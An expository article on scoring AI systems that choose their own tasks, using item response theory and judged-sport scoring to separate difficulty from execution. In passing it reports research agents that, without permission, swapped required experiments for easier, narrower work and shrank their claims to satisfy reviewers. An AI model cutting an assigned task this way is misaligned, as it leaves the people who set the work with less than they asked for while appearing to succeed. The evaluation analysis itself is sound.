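# Scoring AI Systems That Choose Their Own Task: Separating Difficulty from Execution

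## Why a score misleads when the system picks the task

Many tasks used to evaluate AI systems are closed, meaning that every system gets the same question and a marking rule fixes in advance what counts as a right answer. Others are open-ended, such as writing a research paper on a broad question, proving something unsolved, or holding a convincing conversation. In an open-ended task, the system (or the people who built and prompted it) decides much of what the task will be, so the score mixes how hard that task was with how well the system did it.

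*Framing* is everything a system decides for itself about a task: which problem to work on, how to interpret the request, how much to attempt and in what style to answer. *Difficulty* is how hard the attempted task is for a stated group of performers. *Execution* is how well the system carried out the attempted task, by that task's own standard. Suppose two systems are asked to prove something new about prime numbers. One proves a minor lemma without a flaw. The other gets most of the way through a deep theorem but leaves a gap. The first system executed its task better, while the second attempted a harder one, and a single mark out of ten doesn't show whether execution or difficulty earned it. Judges in diving and gymnastics score difficulty and execution separately for this reason.

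### Four choices

Some AI systems that produce whole research papers choose their own problem, run the experiments and write up the result. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of AI agents on open scientific questions, that a weak paper from such a system may reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both. A similar ambiguity arises when a system chooses from a list of unsolved problems. The website erdosproblems.com collects questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs it, has criticised its use as a benchmark for AI, partly because the problems vary hugely in difficulty and in how much work anyone had put into them (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A system that solved five problems from the list could have solved five famous ones or five that nobody had looked at in decades.

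Even when the problem is fixed, a request can be read in more than one way. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the same website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of the answers. Of these, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on an unintended reading, which often made the problem trivial. There is little sign that the agent chose these readings strategically. Mostly, nobody had told it which definitions the website used, so it took a technical term in another valid sense, and in some cases the posted statement was itself faulty. Whatever the cause, the success rate is 31.5% if all technically correct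 answers count and 6.5% if only answers to the intended problem do.

A system also chooses how much to attempt. Lee and colleagues gave each agent a research direction from a working scientist, along with the conditions that a follow-up paper had to meet. They read the logs of 64 runs by hand and found that in 21 of them the agent had, without permission, replaced the required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective. Such cuts can be sensible in research, but they leave a smaller task than the one the scientist set.

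Style is the least obvious of the four because it seems to affect only presentation, but it can change the task, as it did in a Turing test, where a human judge converses by text with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. In June 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human. The organisers, who had set the bar at 30%, announced the first ever pass in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). The program played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the boy's age "makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) records critics' objection that the character served to mask odd responses. Passing for a boy with imperfect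 English is easier than passing for an educated adult, so the 33% measures performance on the easier task, even though the programmers, rather than the program, chose it.

Jones and Bergen (2025) later isolated this effect in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, then picked which one they thought was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, and 36% of the time without that persona. The researchers supplied the persona, which had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

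### A scale for ability and difficulty

Working out how far such choices distort a comparison takes a scale that holds both the performer and the task. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, provides one. These models estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together from a table of results. The simplest of them, the Rasch model, takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and has a single formula:

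p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the chance of success and exp is the exponential function. *Ability* is the single number that the model assigns to a system, on the same scale as difficulty, and p depends only on the gap between the two. When they are equal, p is 50%. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability that a person needs for an even chance of answering it correctly, as Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018) put it in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*.

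The unit of the scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a logit of 0. Rearranging the Rasch formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

and each extra logit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A gap of one logit in the system's favour means a 73% chance of success, two logits mean 88% and three mean 95%. A gap of one logit the other way means 27%.

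The model is crude. It treats every attempt as a success or a failure, gives each system a single ability across all tasks, and assumes that all tasks separate strong from weak performers equally sharply. But it is enough to show the problem, and the problem remains in richer models.

### Two systems change places

Suppose system A has ability 2 and system B has ability 1. When they choose their own tasks, A picks tasks of difficulty 1 and B picks tasks of difficulty −1. The gap between ability and difficulty is then 2 − 1 = 1 logit for A and 1 − (−1) = 2 logits for B. On a task of difficulty 0 that both must attempt, the gap is 2 logits for A and 1 logit for B.

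| System | Ability | Difficulty of the task it picks | Success on that task | Success on a shared task of difficulty 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| B | 1 | −1 | 88% | 73% |

B leads by 15 percentage points when each system chooses its own task, but A leads by 15 points on the shared task. A would have the better chance on a shared task of any difficulty, because under the Rasch model the abler system is always more likely to succeed at the same task. If both attempted B's easy task, A would succeed 95% of the time and B 88%. If both attempted A's harder task, A would succeed 73% of the time and B 50%.

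B leads by one logit on self-chosen work because its task is two logits easier, which more than offsets its one-logit disadvantage in ability. The part of a score that comes from picking favourable tasks is the *choice effect*, and here it is large enough to reverse the ranking.

B's 88% success rate is a sound forecast of what its users will see while B keeps choosing its own tasks, and one could argue that choosing manageable work is a skill. But the rate is a poor forecast of how B will do on a job that somebody else needs done, which is usually what buyers and regulators want to know.

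### Why more of the same data does not help

An evaluator who sees only the 73% and the 88% cannot recover the abilities and difficulties in the table. A's 73% fits any ability one logit above the difficulty, such as an ability of 2 with a difficulty of 1, 0 with −1, or 5 with 4.

Ordinary exams have a mild version of this problem. Pena and colleagues note that maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting such models, cannot estimate abilities and difficulties together until the statistician fixes the scale, usually by setting the average ability to zero. This is harmless when everyone answers the same questions, because adding three logits to every ability and every difficulty leaves all comparisons between candidates unchanged. But if A and B have no task in common, the evaluator can shift A's ability and task difficulty by the same amount, leave B's alone, and fit the data exactly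 as well, so the data cannot determine how A compares with B.

Collecting more self-chosen work only makes the two success rates more precise. Suppose each system attempts 100 tasks of the kind it chooses. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is about 5.5 points, so B's lead of 15 points is a little under three standard errors. With 10,000 tasks each, the standard error falls to about half a point, and the evaluator becomes far more certain of the false conclusion that B is the abler system. Results on a task that both systems attempted would help, as would a rating of each task's difficulty that does not come from the system's own record.

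The Turing-test figures have the same problem. The rise from 36% to 73% is a shift of about 1.6 logits, more than the difference in ability between A and B. The persona may have given GPT-4.5 an easier character to play, one whose short and careless replies needed no excuse, which would be a change in difficulty. Or it may have led the model to imitate a person better, which would be a change in execution. The rate at which interrogators picked the machine as the human doesn't show how much each contributed.

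### Difficult for whom

A task's difficulty depends on which group attempts it, so the example simplified by giving each task one difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared two measures of difficulty on about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. One was an IRT score from the students' results, and the other was how often a language model solved the problem. The researchers trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to estimate both measures from a model's internal activations before it had written anything.

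For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the correlation between the probe's estimate of how hard a problem is for the model and how hard it is for students fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as the model's reasoning setting went from low to high. Some of that fall may be noise, because the probes also became worse at predicting the model's success rate at higher settings. But the probe's estimates predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did at every setting, which is good evidence that difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for students. If a system picks problems that are hard for teenagers but easy for language models, its tasks will therefore be rated hard on a scale based on students' scores, even though they are easy for the system.

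A task's difficulty also depends on the conditions of the attempt. Lugoloobi and colleagues observe that a task that is hard with one try may be much easier with several.

Reputation is a particularly bad measure of difficulty, because a problem can stay open for decades when almost nobody tries to solve it. In November 2025 Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved a statement of Erdős problem 124, which had in a sense been open for thirty years. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom pointed out that Erdős had asked two versions and that Aristotle had proved the easier one. Aristotle did not choose that version, since the formal statement it received had already fixed the reading. The solution was short and at about the level of a competition problem. Bloom, who had simply written the problem up on the site and moved on, doubted that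 many people had ever tried it. Feng and colleagues reached a similar view of the problems that Aletheia resolved, which they thought had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult.

### When the choice is harmless, and when it is not

This problem does not arise when every system gets the same closed task. For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 and stated each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Five AI systems had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per problem. A system could not switch to an easier problem or choose a convenient interpretation, because the checker accepts only a proof of the exact conjecture or of its negation. Partial proofs and good writing earned no credit. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four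 systems solved none. The margin is small, but easier task choices cannot explain it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that much of research consists of the decisions a closed task removes, such as which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question, and when to abandon an approach and start again. To test how agents handle these decisions, they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' authors graded the results.

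The two agents were given fixed questions but could choose nearly everything else. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours. One had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours, having got some positive results from the first. When AI reviewers criticized the soundness of the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. The authors gave the final papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

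Two papers are a small sample, but they show a weakness in open-ended evaluation. These graders had spent months on the same questions, so they could compare each paper with the question it was supposed to answer. A grader who checked only whether the claims followed from the evidence would have had reason to raise the score each time the claims got smaller. Lee and colleagues guard against this by having a scientist list the required conditions before any agent starts work, so an experiment the agent decides to skip still counts as missing.

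## How judged sports score difficulty and execution apart

Gymnasts, divers and figure skaters choose much of what they perform, so the choice effect arises in their sports too. A gymnast decides which skills go into a routine, and a diver picks each dive from a long table. Their federations have written detailed rules to deal with this effect, and each publishes a *tariff*, the credit that a scoring rule attaches to a given difficulty. The rules of the three sports differ in who decides what an athlete attempted and in how they combine that decision with the marks for quality.

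### Gymnastics adds two scores

In men's artistic gymnastics, separate panels of judges score a routine's difficulty and its execution. Under FIG's *Code of Points 2025-2028* (2024), the international federation's rulebook, nine judges score each routine at world championships and Olympic Games. Two of them form the D-jury, which sets the difficulty score, or D-score. They record the whole routine in symbols, evaluate it independently and then agree on one score. The other seven form the E-jury and may not consult anyone. Each adds up deductions, in tenths of a point, for faults of technique, body position and composition. The two highest and two lowest totals are dropped, and the average of the remaining three is subtracted from 10 to give the execution score, or E-score. The final score is the D-score plus the E-score, minus penalties for faults such as stepping out of bounds.

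On every apparatus except the vault, a table gives each skill, or *element*, a letter from A, worth 0.1, to J, worth 1.0. The dismount and the best seven other elements count. Suppose a gymnast on the parallel bars performs four D elements (0.4 each), three C elements (0.3 each) and a D dismount, for a total of 2.9. The code also sorts elements into groups and adds 0.5 for each of the three main groups in which the gymnast performs an element rated D or harder. If this routine does so in all three, it gains 1.5. The dismount's value of 0.4 is also added a second time, which brings the D-score to 4.8. With an E-score of 8.5, the routine scores 13.3.

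Suppose he replaces one of the C elements with an F, worth 0.6, and his other elements still cover the groups. His D-score rises to 5.1, so the change raises his total only if it adds less than 0.3 in deductions. With an E-score of 8.2, his total is still 13.3. If he falls during the F element, the D-jury gives it no value, so his D-score drops to 4.5, and the E-jury also deducts for the fall. Under the code, he may repeat the missed element for credit before he continues.

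The E-score cannot exceed 10, while the code gives no maximum for the D-score. Counting only eight elements, each worth at most 1.0, limits the D-score in practice.

Rotthoff (2020), in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, traces this arrangement to a judging controversy at the 2004 Olympic Games, after which the federation rebuilt its scoring system. The new rules came into use after the 2005 world championships and replaced a single mark with a ceiling of 10. The best-known complaint from 2004 was about difficulty. Judges gave Yang Tae-young of South Korea a start value of 9.9 for a parallel bars routine that was worth 10, and he finished third in the all-around, 0.049 points behind the winner. Officials now display the D-score and the E-score separately, so a coach can see which to question.

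### Diving multiplies

In diving, a formula rather than a jury sets the difficulty of a dive. Under World Aquatics' *Competition Regulations* (2024), the degree of difficulty of a springboard dive is the sum of five components: the number of somersaults, the position of the body in flight, the twists, the approach (for instance forward or backward) and what the rules call an unnatural entry, in which the diver cannot see the water before reaching it. The sums for two backward dives in the tuck position from the 3-metre board are as follows.

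| Component | 3½ somersaults | 2½ somersaults |
|---|---|---|
| Somersaults | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Flight position | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Twists | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Approach | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unnatural entry | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Degree of difficulty | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The difficulty rating depends on the conditions as well as the movement. From the 1-metre board, where the diver has less time in the air, the dive with 2½ somersaults rates 3.0. More somersaults do not always mean a higher rating. Three backward somersaults in the tuck position from 3 metres rate only 2.5, partly because the diver can see the water before entry.

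In diving, usually five judges each give a mark from 0 to 10 in half-point steps (McGee, Downey and Berg, *Measuring Sources of Bias in Diving Competitions*, 2023). Scorers add the middle three marks and multiply the sum by the degree of difficulty. Three marks of 7.0 for the dive with 3½ somersaults give 21 × 3.6 = 75.6 points, and three marks of 9.0 for the dive with 2½ somersaults give 27 × 2.8 = 75.6 points. The diver who attempts the harder dive can therefore receive counting marks that are each two points lower and still tie.

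### Skating adjusts each element by a percentage

Figure skating scores the difficulty and execution of each element separately. Under the International Skating Union's *Figure Skating Rules*, a technical panel of three officials from different countries identifies each element as the skater performs it. They can check a slow-motion replay and settle disagreements by majority. Each element has a published base value. Up to nine judges then grade how well the skater performed it, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average grade, excluding the highest and lowest, raises or lowers the element's score from its base value. According to the Union's *Figure Skating Judging System*, each step on the grading scale is worth 10% of the base value in singles and pairs and 16% in ice dance.

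Pairs skaters perform throw jumps, in which one partner throws the other, who lands alone. U.S. Figure Skating's *Scoring Guide* lists 2024 base values of 7.50 points for a throw quadruple Lutz and 6.00 for a throw triple Axel. Each grade step for execution adds or subtracts 10% of the base value, so a quadruple Lutz graded −2 earns 6.00, the same as a triple Axel graded 0. Good execution also adds more points to the harder jump, with a grade of +3 adding 2.25 to the Lutz and 1.80 to the Axel.

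This works much like diving's multiplication, except that execution can take away only part of the value. A diver with three marks of 0 gets nothing for the dive, whatever its difficulty, but a skating pair with the worst grade on a quadruple Lutz keeps half the base value, or 3.75 points, minus a separate one-point deduction if there is a fall. Skating judges also mark composition, presentation and skating skills across the whole programme, so part of the total explicitly rewards style.

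### Crediting what the athlete did

Published difficulty values are of little use if athletes can claim credit for things they did not do, so one precaution is to make athletes declare their plans beforehand. The ISU's *Special Regulations & Technical Rules* (2018) require skaters to submit a programme content sheet listing the elements they intend to perform. World Aquatics' *Competition Regulations* (2025) have a section on the "statement of dives", the list that a diver hands in before competing. Rotthoff notes that gymnastics officials post the difficulty of a vault before the gymnast performs it.

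Declaring content in advance matters most when the content is new. A gymnast who wants credit for an element missing from the tables must submit it at least 24 hours before the official practice session, so it is first assessed before anyone has seen whether he can do it well in competition. The federation confirms the value only after analysing the performance. An AI evaluator could similarly have a system state which problem it intends to solve, and get that problem rated before the answer arrives.

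In skating, the technical panel scores the element it saw, even if the skater declared a different one. U.S. Figure Skating's *Levels of Difficulty Singles* (2025) sets out the rules for jumps that fall short of full rotation in the 2025/26 season. A jump missing more than a quarter of a revolution but less than half receives 80% of its base value. If it is missing half a revolution or more, the panel downgrades it to the value of the same jump with one revolution fewer, so a quadruple scores as a triple. The ISU's *Communication No. 2788* (2026) applies the same rotation rules in 2026/27, and a jump that does not meet the requirements of the short programme receives no value there.

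The gymnastics D-jury makes similar decisions. It gives no value to a static position the gymnast fails to hold, an element he completes with a helper's assistance, or one he interrupts by falling. If he performs a straight-body element with a distinct tuck, he normally gets the value of the tucked version. A twist that is off by more than 90 degrees usually earns nothing, but in some cases the jury can credit an easier element instead. By the same logic, a system that proves an easier version of an Erdős problem would get credit for that version instead of full marks or zero.

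These rules make the two scores overlap. A jump that is short of rotation loses part of its base value, and the judges are also supposed to lower its grade. Under the FIG code, the E-jury will normally take severe deductions for an element so poor that the D-jury refuses to recognise it. In either case, one fault lowers both scores. There is a case for this, because without the loss of difficulty credit a gymnast might gain by attempting skills far beyond his ability and accepting the deductions. But it means that a D-score depends partly on execution. On most apparatus the D-jury also adds 0.1 to the D-score for landing a sufficiently hard dismount without a step, which rewards execution.

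### Limits on what athletes may choose

Even when judges recognise skills honestly, an athlete could build a performance from a few favourite skills, so the codes require variety. On most gymnastics apparatus, a routine should include elements from three groups and end with a dismount, while floor exercise has four groups. A gymnast who skips a group loses the credit for it. No more than four elements from the same group can count among the best seven.

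High-school diving in the United States limits the difficulty divers can choose, as McGee and colleagues describe. In the larger meets, each diver performs 11 dives, with at least two from each of five groups. Five are "voluntary" dives, whose degrees of difficulty may total no more than 9.0. The other six are "optional" dives, whose degrees of difficulty must total at least 11.5 for girls and 12.0 for boys. Because of the cap, divers cannot gain much from extra difficulty in the voluntary dives, so execution largely decides that part of the contest. The minimum keeps them from choosing only easy optional dives.

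In gymnastics, a repeated element earns no further difficulty credit, with a few exceptions on the pommel horse and rings. In high-school diving, all 11 dives must be different, and a forward 1½ somersault counts as the same dive whether it is done in pike or tuck. The people who write such rules have to judge when two attempts are variations on one task.

Figure skating also limits how many elements count toward a score. In the 2026/27 season, a singles free skate may contain at most six jump elements, according to Golden Skate's *ISU Congress 2026 Day 2* (2026). Under the 2018 rules, surplus elements earned nothing and only the first permitted attempts at an element counted, so a skater who fell on a jump could not keep trying and have the judges score only the successful attempt. Without such a rule, a high score would depend partly on the number of tries.

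A gymnast could also avoid faults by doing almost nothing. Since each execution judge starts from 10, a routine of one perfect element would receive a full E-score. The code therefore deducts 3.0 points from the final score for a routine of five elements and one more point for each further missing element, up to 7.0 for a routine of one. An empty routine loses all 10. Up to eight elements can count, but a routine of six or seven receives no penalty, so a gymnast can leave out a risky skill and lose only its difficulty credit.

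### Revising the tariff

Any table of difficulty values will set some elements too high and others too low, and athletes have an incentive to find out which. Federations revise their tables partly for this reason. The ISU's values come from a group of experts that includes experienced skaters and coaches, and its technical committees review them every year. The ISU published the singles and pairs values for 2026/27 on 2 June 2026. Slater's *ISU 2026-27 Scale of Values in Figure Skating* describes small changes to the values of triple and quadruple jumps, somewhat larger changes to pairs lifts, and fixed values for new choreographic elements. She expects even modest changes to affect how skaters and coaches plan their programmes.

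Sometimes the scale for execution changes too. For the 2017/18 season, the ISU's *Communication No. 2089* set grades from −3 to +3 and listed a fixed number of points for each grade on each element. The present scale has 11 grades and uses percentage steps. Scores from before and after such a change are hard to compare, even for the same programme skated in the same way.

When the gymnastics federation removes an element from its code, the element loses its difficulty value. Diving's formula adds up component values, so changing one component changes the rating of every dive that contains it. The formula can also rate a dive that nobody has yet performed in competition, which a table based on past results could not do. Its ratings are only as good as the component values, and adding them assumes that each component contributes the same amount whatever it is combined with. World Aquatics relaxes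 that assumption in places. For example, the allowance for a pike position depends on the direction of the dive and the number of somersaults.

### Do execution judges reward difficulty?

Execution judges can still know how hard a performance is when other people score its difficulty. Rotthoff points out that most gymnastics judges have seen most elite gymnasts' routines before, at least during the warm-up. In skating, the name of each element appears on the judges' screens before they grade it. Judges show *difficulty bias* if they mark a hard element more generously than an easy one performed equally well.

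*The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score* (Morgan and Rotthoff, 2014) introduced the term "difficulty bias". Morgan and Rotthoff used results from the 2009 world championships in London, the first under the new scoring to have no team competition. Team competitions affect the order in which gymnasts compete, which may itself influence marks. They found that gymnasts who attempted harder routines received higher execution scores, even after controlling for other known biases. They called the evidence strong but acknowledged "some identification challenges", meaning problems in separating a judging bias from other causes of the same pattern.

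The other obvious cause is ability. Better gymnasts attempt harder routines and perform them more cleanly, so even two fair panels would give the same athletes high scores for both difficulty and execution. Morgan and Rotthoff controlled for whether a gymnast came from a leading country, but gymnasts from the same country also vary widely in ability.

Rotthoff's later study deals with this better. It covers 1,239 scores from the 2013 world championships in Antwerp, where officials assigned starting positions at random. To make scores comparable across apparatus, Rotthoff expressed each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. He then used *athlete fixed effects*, which give each gymnast a separate baseline, to test whether a gymnast's execution score is higher on the apparatus where her difficulty score is higher. General ability, fitness and fame stay the same across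 a gymnast's events, so they cannot produce the result.

For the 134 women, harder routines still drew higher execution scores. The estimate for difficulty was 0.195, with a standard error of 0.070, and the estimate for its square was −0.147. The fitted change in execution, relative to a routine of average difficulty, is therefore

0.195 × difficulty − 0.147 × difficulty²

with both scores in standard deviations. The negative square makes the curve bend, so the relation is weaker than "harder means higher" suggests. A routine one standard deviation easier than average has an execution score 0.34 standard deviations lower. Going up from average difficulty, the gain peaks at 0.06 standard deviations, when the routine is 0.66 standard deviations harder than average, and then shrinks. On the actual scoring scale that peak is worth only 0.05 to 0.07 points, depending on the apparatus. The lower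 mark for the easy routine amounts to between 0.24 and 0.35 points.

For the 258 men, the corresponding estimate was −0.009 (standard error 0.068), and the squared term was also close to zero. Rotthoff concludes that difficulty bias affects women but not men. The women's and men's estimates do differ by about two standard errors, but the men's result is compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

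Rotthoff illustrates the bias's possible effect with the Romanian gymnast Larisa Iordache, who came fourth in the women's all-around. A routine one standard deviation harder on the uneven bars would have added 0.89 to her difficulty score. That alone would not have been enough for third place, but the resulting execution bonus would have lifted her onto the podium. However, the women's estimates support this only for a gymnast who starts from fairly low difficulty. A gymnast already 0.66 standard deviations above average difficulty should expect a lower execution mark if she makes her routine harder.

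### How far fixed effects settle the matter

Fixed effects remove only the abilities that a gymnast carries from one apparatus to another. Many gymnasts have a favourite event. Someone who is especially good on the balance beam will probably choose a hard routine there and perform it well, but perform an easier vault less cleanly. Her difficulty and execution scores will then rise and fall together even if the judging is unbiased.

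Another problem is that Rotthoff treats the difficulty score as determined by the athlete, but it records what the D-jury credited. If a gymnast falls from the beam, she may lose credit for the element and also take a deduction for the fall. Bad routines would then score low on both difficulty and execution, which would fit the women's curve, where most of the effect is among routines of low difficulty. The lowest difficulty score in the data was 6.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest execution score was 9.1 below. A few routines this extreme could have a large influence on an estimate that includes a squared term. The 2013 rules differed in detail from today's, so it is uncertain how much this problem contributed.

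Men also have favourite events and fall, which makes it harder to explain the women's result by either factor alone. But harder routines are normally harder to execute cleanly, which tends to lower execution scores as difficulty scores rise. An estimate near zero for men could therefore mean that some generosity towards hard routines offsets their extra faults.

Reputation may also influence the scores. When Rotthoff let the effect vary by whether a woman's country was a leading one on that apparatus, the extra effect for women from leading countries was 0.85 and statistically significant. The effect for other women fell to 0.12 and was no longer significant. Rotthoff reads this as a larger bonus for women from the best-trained countries, but it could also mean that their difficult routines on those apparatus really were better.

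The study gives reasonable grounds to suspect difficulty bias among the women's judges but does not establish it. Rotthoff says the ideal test would assign difficulty at random, which a gymnastics championship cannot do. An evaluator grading an AI system's written answers could come closer by showing the same answer to two groups of graders and telling only one group that the problem is hard. A gap between the groups' marks could not come from the quality of the answer. The same design would work for AI judges, which may also be swayed by presentation.

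### Harder dives get lower marks

In high-school diving, by contrast, divers tended to get lower marks on hard dives than on easy ones. McGee and colleagues analysed 39,105 dives by 1,911 divers at 261 meets between 2017 and 2022. They scored each dive by the sum of its middle three marks, before multiplication by difficulty, and compared it with the diver's average over all dives, which they used as a measure of ability. Dives with a degree of difficulty between 1.2 and 1.6 tended to score above the diver's average and those rated 2.1 or more tended to score below it, although the pattern was uneven in between.

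In a statistical model that controlled for age and round of competition, each extra point of difficulty was associated with a drop in the sum of three marks of 3.26 for girls and 2.20 for boys, or about 1.1 and 0.7 per judge. McGee and colleagues describe this as the reverse of the usual difficulty bias, with judges treating harder dives more harshly. They also acknowledge that their data don't account for several confounding factors.

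Divers may get lower marks on hard dives because they do them worse and the judges notice. This is a simpler explanation than bias, which assumes that a diver should do every dive equally well. Earlier work by Luedeker and McGee, which the study cites, supports it by showing that trained judges' marks closely matched video measurements such as splash height and entry angle. Without such measurements for the high-school dives, we cannot tell whether a lower mark for a hard dive reflects harsh judging or a poor dive.

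McGee and colleagues' estimates do not support, as general advice, their suggestion that divers do better to perform an easier dive well than a hard dive badly. The marks they studied have not yet been multiplied by the dive's difficulty. For example, a girl who would get three marks of 5 on a dive of difficulty 2.0 would score 30 points. On a dive of difficulty 2.5, the model predicts that her three marks would add up to about 13.4 instead of 15, which gives 33.4 points when multiplied by 2.5.

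## Rate the difficulty of what was attempted

Sports federations can publish a table of difficulty ratings in advance because athletes choose from a limited set of moves. AI systems attempt far more varied work, so an evaluator often has to rate a task that isn't in any table. Two of the six methods below use a *reference panel*, a fixed group of people or systems whose results are used to calibrate difficulty.

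| Method | Cost | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's table | Some expert time per task | Experts know what the performers find hard | Labels go out of date |
| Formula over components | Research to find the components, then almost nothing | Components contribute the same amount in every task | It misses any source of difficulty outside the formula |
| Time a skilled person needs | Hours or days of expert work per task | What takes people long is hard for the systems too | Long but routine tasks look hard |
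| Failure rate of a panel | Many attempts at every task | The panel behaves like a single performer | Tasks that everyone or no one solves get no usable number |
| Fitted IRT model | Many attempts, though with gaps allowed | One ability per system and one difficulty per task | Small or uniform panels give unstable estimates |
| Rating by a language model | One model call per task | The text shows how hard the task is | Ratings bunch at the easy end |

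### Labels, formulas and working time

LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard. *PerfArena* (2026) ran 13 language models on 33 problems from each level, in seven programming languages. Eleven of the models had success rates of at least 90% at every level, so the labels do little to tell those models apart. The level makes more difference for a weaker model such as GPT-5.4 mini, whose success rate fell from 99% on easy problems to 73% on hard ones.

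Human difficulty labels can also fail to match what is hard for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated task difficulty by fitting a Rasch model to the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. It then compared these estimates with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the tasks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The correlation for the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

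A formula, like the one for dives, works best when the tasks are uniform. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) varied the number of terms and the number of digits in arithmetic sums and recorded how often a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, got them right. With three terms of three digits, it succeeded 93% of the time. Raising one of the two counts to six lowered the rate to 82%, raising the other lowered it to 76%, and raising both lowered it to 56%. If the two effects added up in logits, the last figure would be 52%. Finer properties of the sums, such as the largest intermediate total, explained almost nothing more. An additive formula is therefore nearly right for these sums, but a research question has no similar pair of counts to put into one.

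The difficulty of almost any task can be measured by the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has these times for 170 software and research tasks, for people who know the field but not the particular task. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the same tasks' difficulty from AI systems' results. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, and this linear relationship accounted for 81% of the variation. Each unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder takes a person about 11.5 times as long.

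The fit is close partly because the tasks range from single computer operations to AI research. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) reports a rank correlation of only about 0.42 for a similar calibration on 1,676 tasks from a wider mix of benchmarks. Timing humans is also slow and expensive, and each new benchmark needs its own study.

### Converting a failure rate into logits

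Running several AI systems on a task directly measures how difficult it is for AI systems. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual test of coding agents, ran six models five times each on every task and pooled each task's 30 results. It classed a task as easy if at least two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, hard if fewer than a third did, and medium otherwise.

Rearranging the Rasch formula turns such a success rate, p, into a number on the logit scale:

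difficulty = panel ability − ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the panel has an ability of 0 and succeeds in 27% of its attempts. Since ln(0.27 / 0.73) is about −1, the task has a difficulty of about 1 logit. With 30 independent attempts, the standard error is about 0.4 logits. The true uncertainty is larger when the same model makes several of the attempts, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

This conversion treats the panel as a single performer, which can mislead. For example, two systems with abilities of 2 and −2 have an average ability of 0. On a task of difficulty 1, the stronger system succeeds 73% of the time and the weaker one 5%, for a pooled rate of 39%. The formula converts that rate to a difficulty of 0.45 instead of 1. Gaps in the record add further error, because if only the strongest systems have tried the hard tasks, those tasks will look easier than they are.

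### Fitting a two-parameter model

A fitted IRT model deals with both problems by estimating each system's ability separately. To the Rasch model's difficulty, the two-parameter model adds *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the chance of success on a task rises with ability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Difficulty is still the ability that gives an even chance of success. A system one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if the discrimination is 1, as in the Rasch model, 88% if it is 2, and 62% if it is 0.5. At a discrimination of 0, every system has a 50% chance, so the result provides no information about ability. Discrimination also affects the conversion from success rate to difficulty. For a panel of ability 0, a success rate of 27% means a difficulty of 0.5 when the discrimination is 2, and a difficulty of 2 when it is 0.5.

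To calibrate the model, an evaluator first picks a panel with a wide range of ability and no members that are near copies of one another. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) chose 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more.

The results go into a table that has one row per system and one column per task, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Cells can stay empty, and Liu and colleagues had results for only 51% of theirs. Where METR had run a system several times on a task, they entered 1 if at least half the attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a system that succeeds half the time gets the same entry as one that always succeeds. Krsteski and Meyer avoid this by entering every attempt separately.

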